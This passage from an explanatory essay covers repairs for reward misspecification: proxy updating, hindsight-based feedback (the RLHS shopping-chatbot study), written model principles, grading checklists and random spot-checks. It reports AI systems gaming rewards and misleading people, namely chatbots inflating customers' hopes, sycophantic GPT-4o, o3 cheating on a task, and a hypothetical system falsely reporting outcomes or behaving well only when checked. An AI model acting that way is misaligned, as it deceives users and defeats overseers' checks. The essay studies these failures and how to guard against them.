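People can do some of the correcting themselves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorem covers the harm from a fixed, incomplete proxy, also studied letting a person replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a robot could ruin something the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in something the proxy includes. The only safe course then is to switch the robot off immediately.

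The outlook is much better if the robot wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from one thing goes into another. The person should then reward whatever would currently do the most good per unit of resources. The effort example starts with 1 unit of calm and 5 of nutrition, so the parent should reward calm. Once there are 5 units of each, an extra unit of either is worth the same, and the parent should stop. A parent who arrived late and found 9 units of calm and 1 of nutrition should reward nutrition instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each step improves matters as long as the person checks often enough relative to how fast the robot changes the world. If the robot can also hold everything outside the proxy constant, repeated updates lead to the best possible outcome.

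This is a more hopeful result than the theorem, and closer to how careful organisations use targets. But it requires the parent to see how well the child is eating, which the microphone did not record. The model also assumes that people can restore whatever the robot has run down, which is true after a week of poor meals but not after the loss of a tooth.

### Judging after the event

Raters don't have to guess the consequences of a chatbot's advice if they see them before rating it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. A chatbot rated at the end of a conversation gets higher ratings by raising the customer's hopes, whether or not the product meets them. In their method, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, for example that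 the new television lacks the 8K resolution the customer needed. The simulated customer gives a rating only after seeing this outcome.

The outcome can be simulated because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. A chatbot can convince a customer that a television has 8K resolution, but this doesn't change the television in the simulation, so the claim earns no reward.

With ordinary feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell. Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots that differed in when they had received feedback during training. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their needs. The value of a purchase was −1 if it failed to meet the requirement, and otherwise the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. Buying nothing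 counted as 0.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

If a company had asked its customers for a rating straight away, it would have found no meaningful difference between these chatbots, even though the average customer of the first would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight also made the model more accurate on other subjects. Its average score on one set of tests for made-up answers rose from 0.44 to 0.50.

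The study is good evidence about simple purchases. Participants had one stated requirement, chose from a short list of questions, read answers written in advance and learned immediately whether the product was suitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulation. A simulator's errors also matter even if the chatbot can't influence them. If the household's simulator underestimated tooth decay, the system would learn that sweets are fine.

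Real consequences avoid this problem but arrive slowly. A parent who rates every evening at bedtime gives 365 ratings a year, while a dentist who sees the child twice a year gives two. Each of the dentist's ratings covers about 180 evenings and doesn't show which sweets did the damage. The child might need several fillings before the system had learned from them. The best compromise is probably an outcome that comes soon and is closely tied to the goal. Whether the child has eaten dinner is clear within a couple of hours, and it is a far better guide to health than whether the crying stopped within a minute.

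### Putting the goal into words

Developers also write down how they want their systems to behave. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to care about users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes. It tells the models not to flatter users or encourage more use or reliance than is good for the user. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship does them good, not out of compulsion. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

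OpenAI has included a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, since at least February 2025. It also tells its models not to treat the company's revenue as a goal of their own. In October 2025 it added guidance on supporting users' ties with other people and not encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

In the method that Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and these judgements supply the reward. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that people found the resulting assistant less harmful and less evasive than one trained on human ratings of harmlessness.

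Instructing models after training has had mixed results. In the FIGS tests, instructions reduced flattery but sometimes also warmth, while telling o3 not to cheat made no difference on METR's task. OpenAI had had a rule against sycophancy for about two months when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Written principles evidently change behaviour when they shape the training, but a reward that favours something else can override them. There is little public evidence yet on whether the passages about wellbeing benefit users.

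Some developers turn principles into checklists, which a grader applies to each answer. The parent could likewise award 5 points if the child eats dinner, 3 if somebody finds out why the child was crying, and 2 if the child is calm within half an hour. A sweet now earns 2 points, and a story or an early dinner earns 7. Calling the parent, who finds out what is wrong and cooks, earns all 10. The checklist reverses the original ranking and gives the system a sensible reason to fetch a person.

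The checklist also teaches the system to call the parent at every whimper, because it has no item for letting the parent work. The parent can add one, and then notice another omission. A checklist is easier to inspect and correct than a single number from a reward model. But it is still a proxy, and the grader has to know whether each item is true. If the system writes its own report of the evening, it could earn 5 points by falsely reporting that the child ate dinner.

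### What people still have to find out

| Repair | What people must know or measure |
| --- | --- |
| Patching | Which trick the system is using, often after it has worked for some time |
| Penalty for leaving a trusted policy | A policy worth trusting, and how well the proxy tracks the goal under it |
| Early stopping | How far the true objective might differ from the proxy |
| Quantilisation | How often the trusted source does harm |
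| Discounting for disagreement | Ratings from people or models that don't share the same mistakes |
| Robust training | A realistic correlation between the proxy and the goal |
| Inverse reward design | Which situations the designer had in mind |
| Assistance games | How people's behaviour relates to their wishes, including when they choose badly |
| Updating the proxy | What matters most now, checked often enough to keep up |
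| Feedback after the event | The consequences, or a simulator that predicts them well |
| Principles and checklists | What belongs on the list, and whether the system has complied |

Most of these repairs require somebody to check the goal itself at least sometimes. To estimate how well quiet tracks eating, the parent has to know whether the child ate on a sample of evenings. The sample needn't be large. If the parent looks at the child's plate on one evening in five, a system that gives sweets every evening has about a 4 percent chance of going unnoticed for two weeks. The parent should choose those evenings at random, so that the system can't learn to serve dinner only when the plate will be checked.
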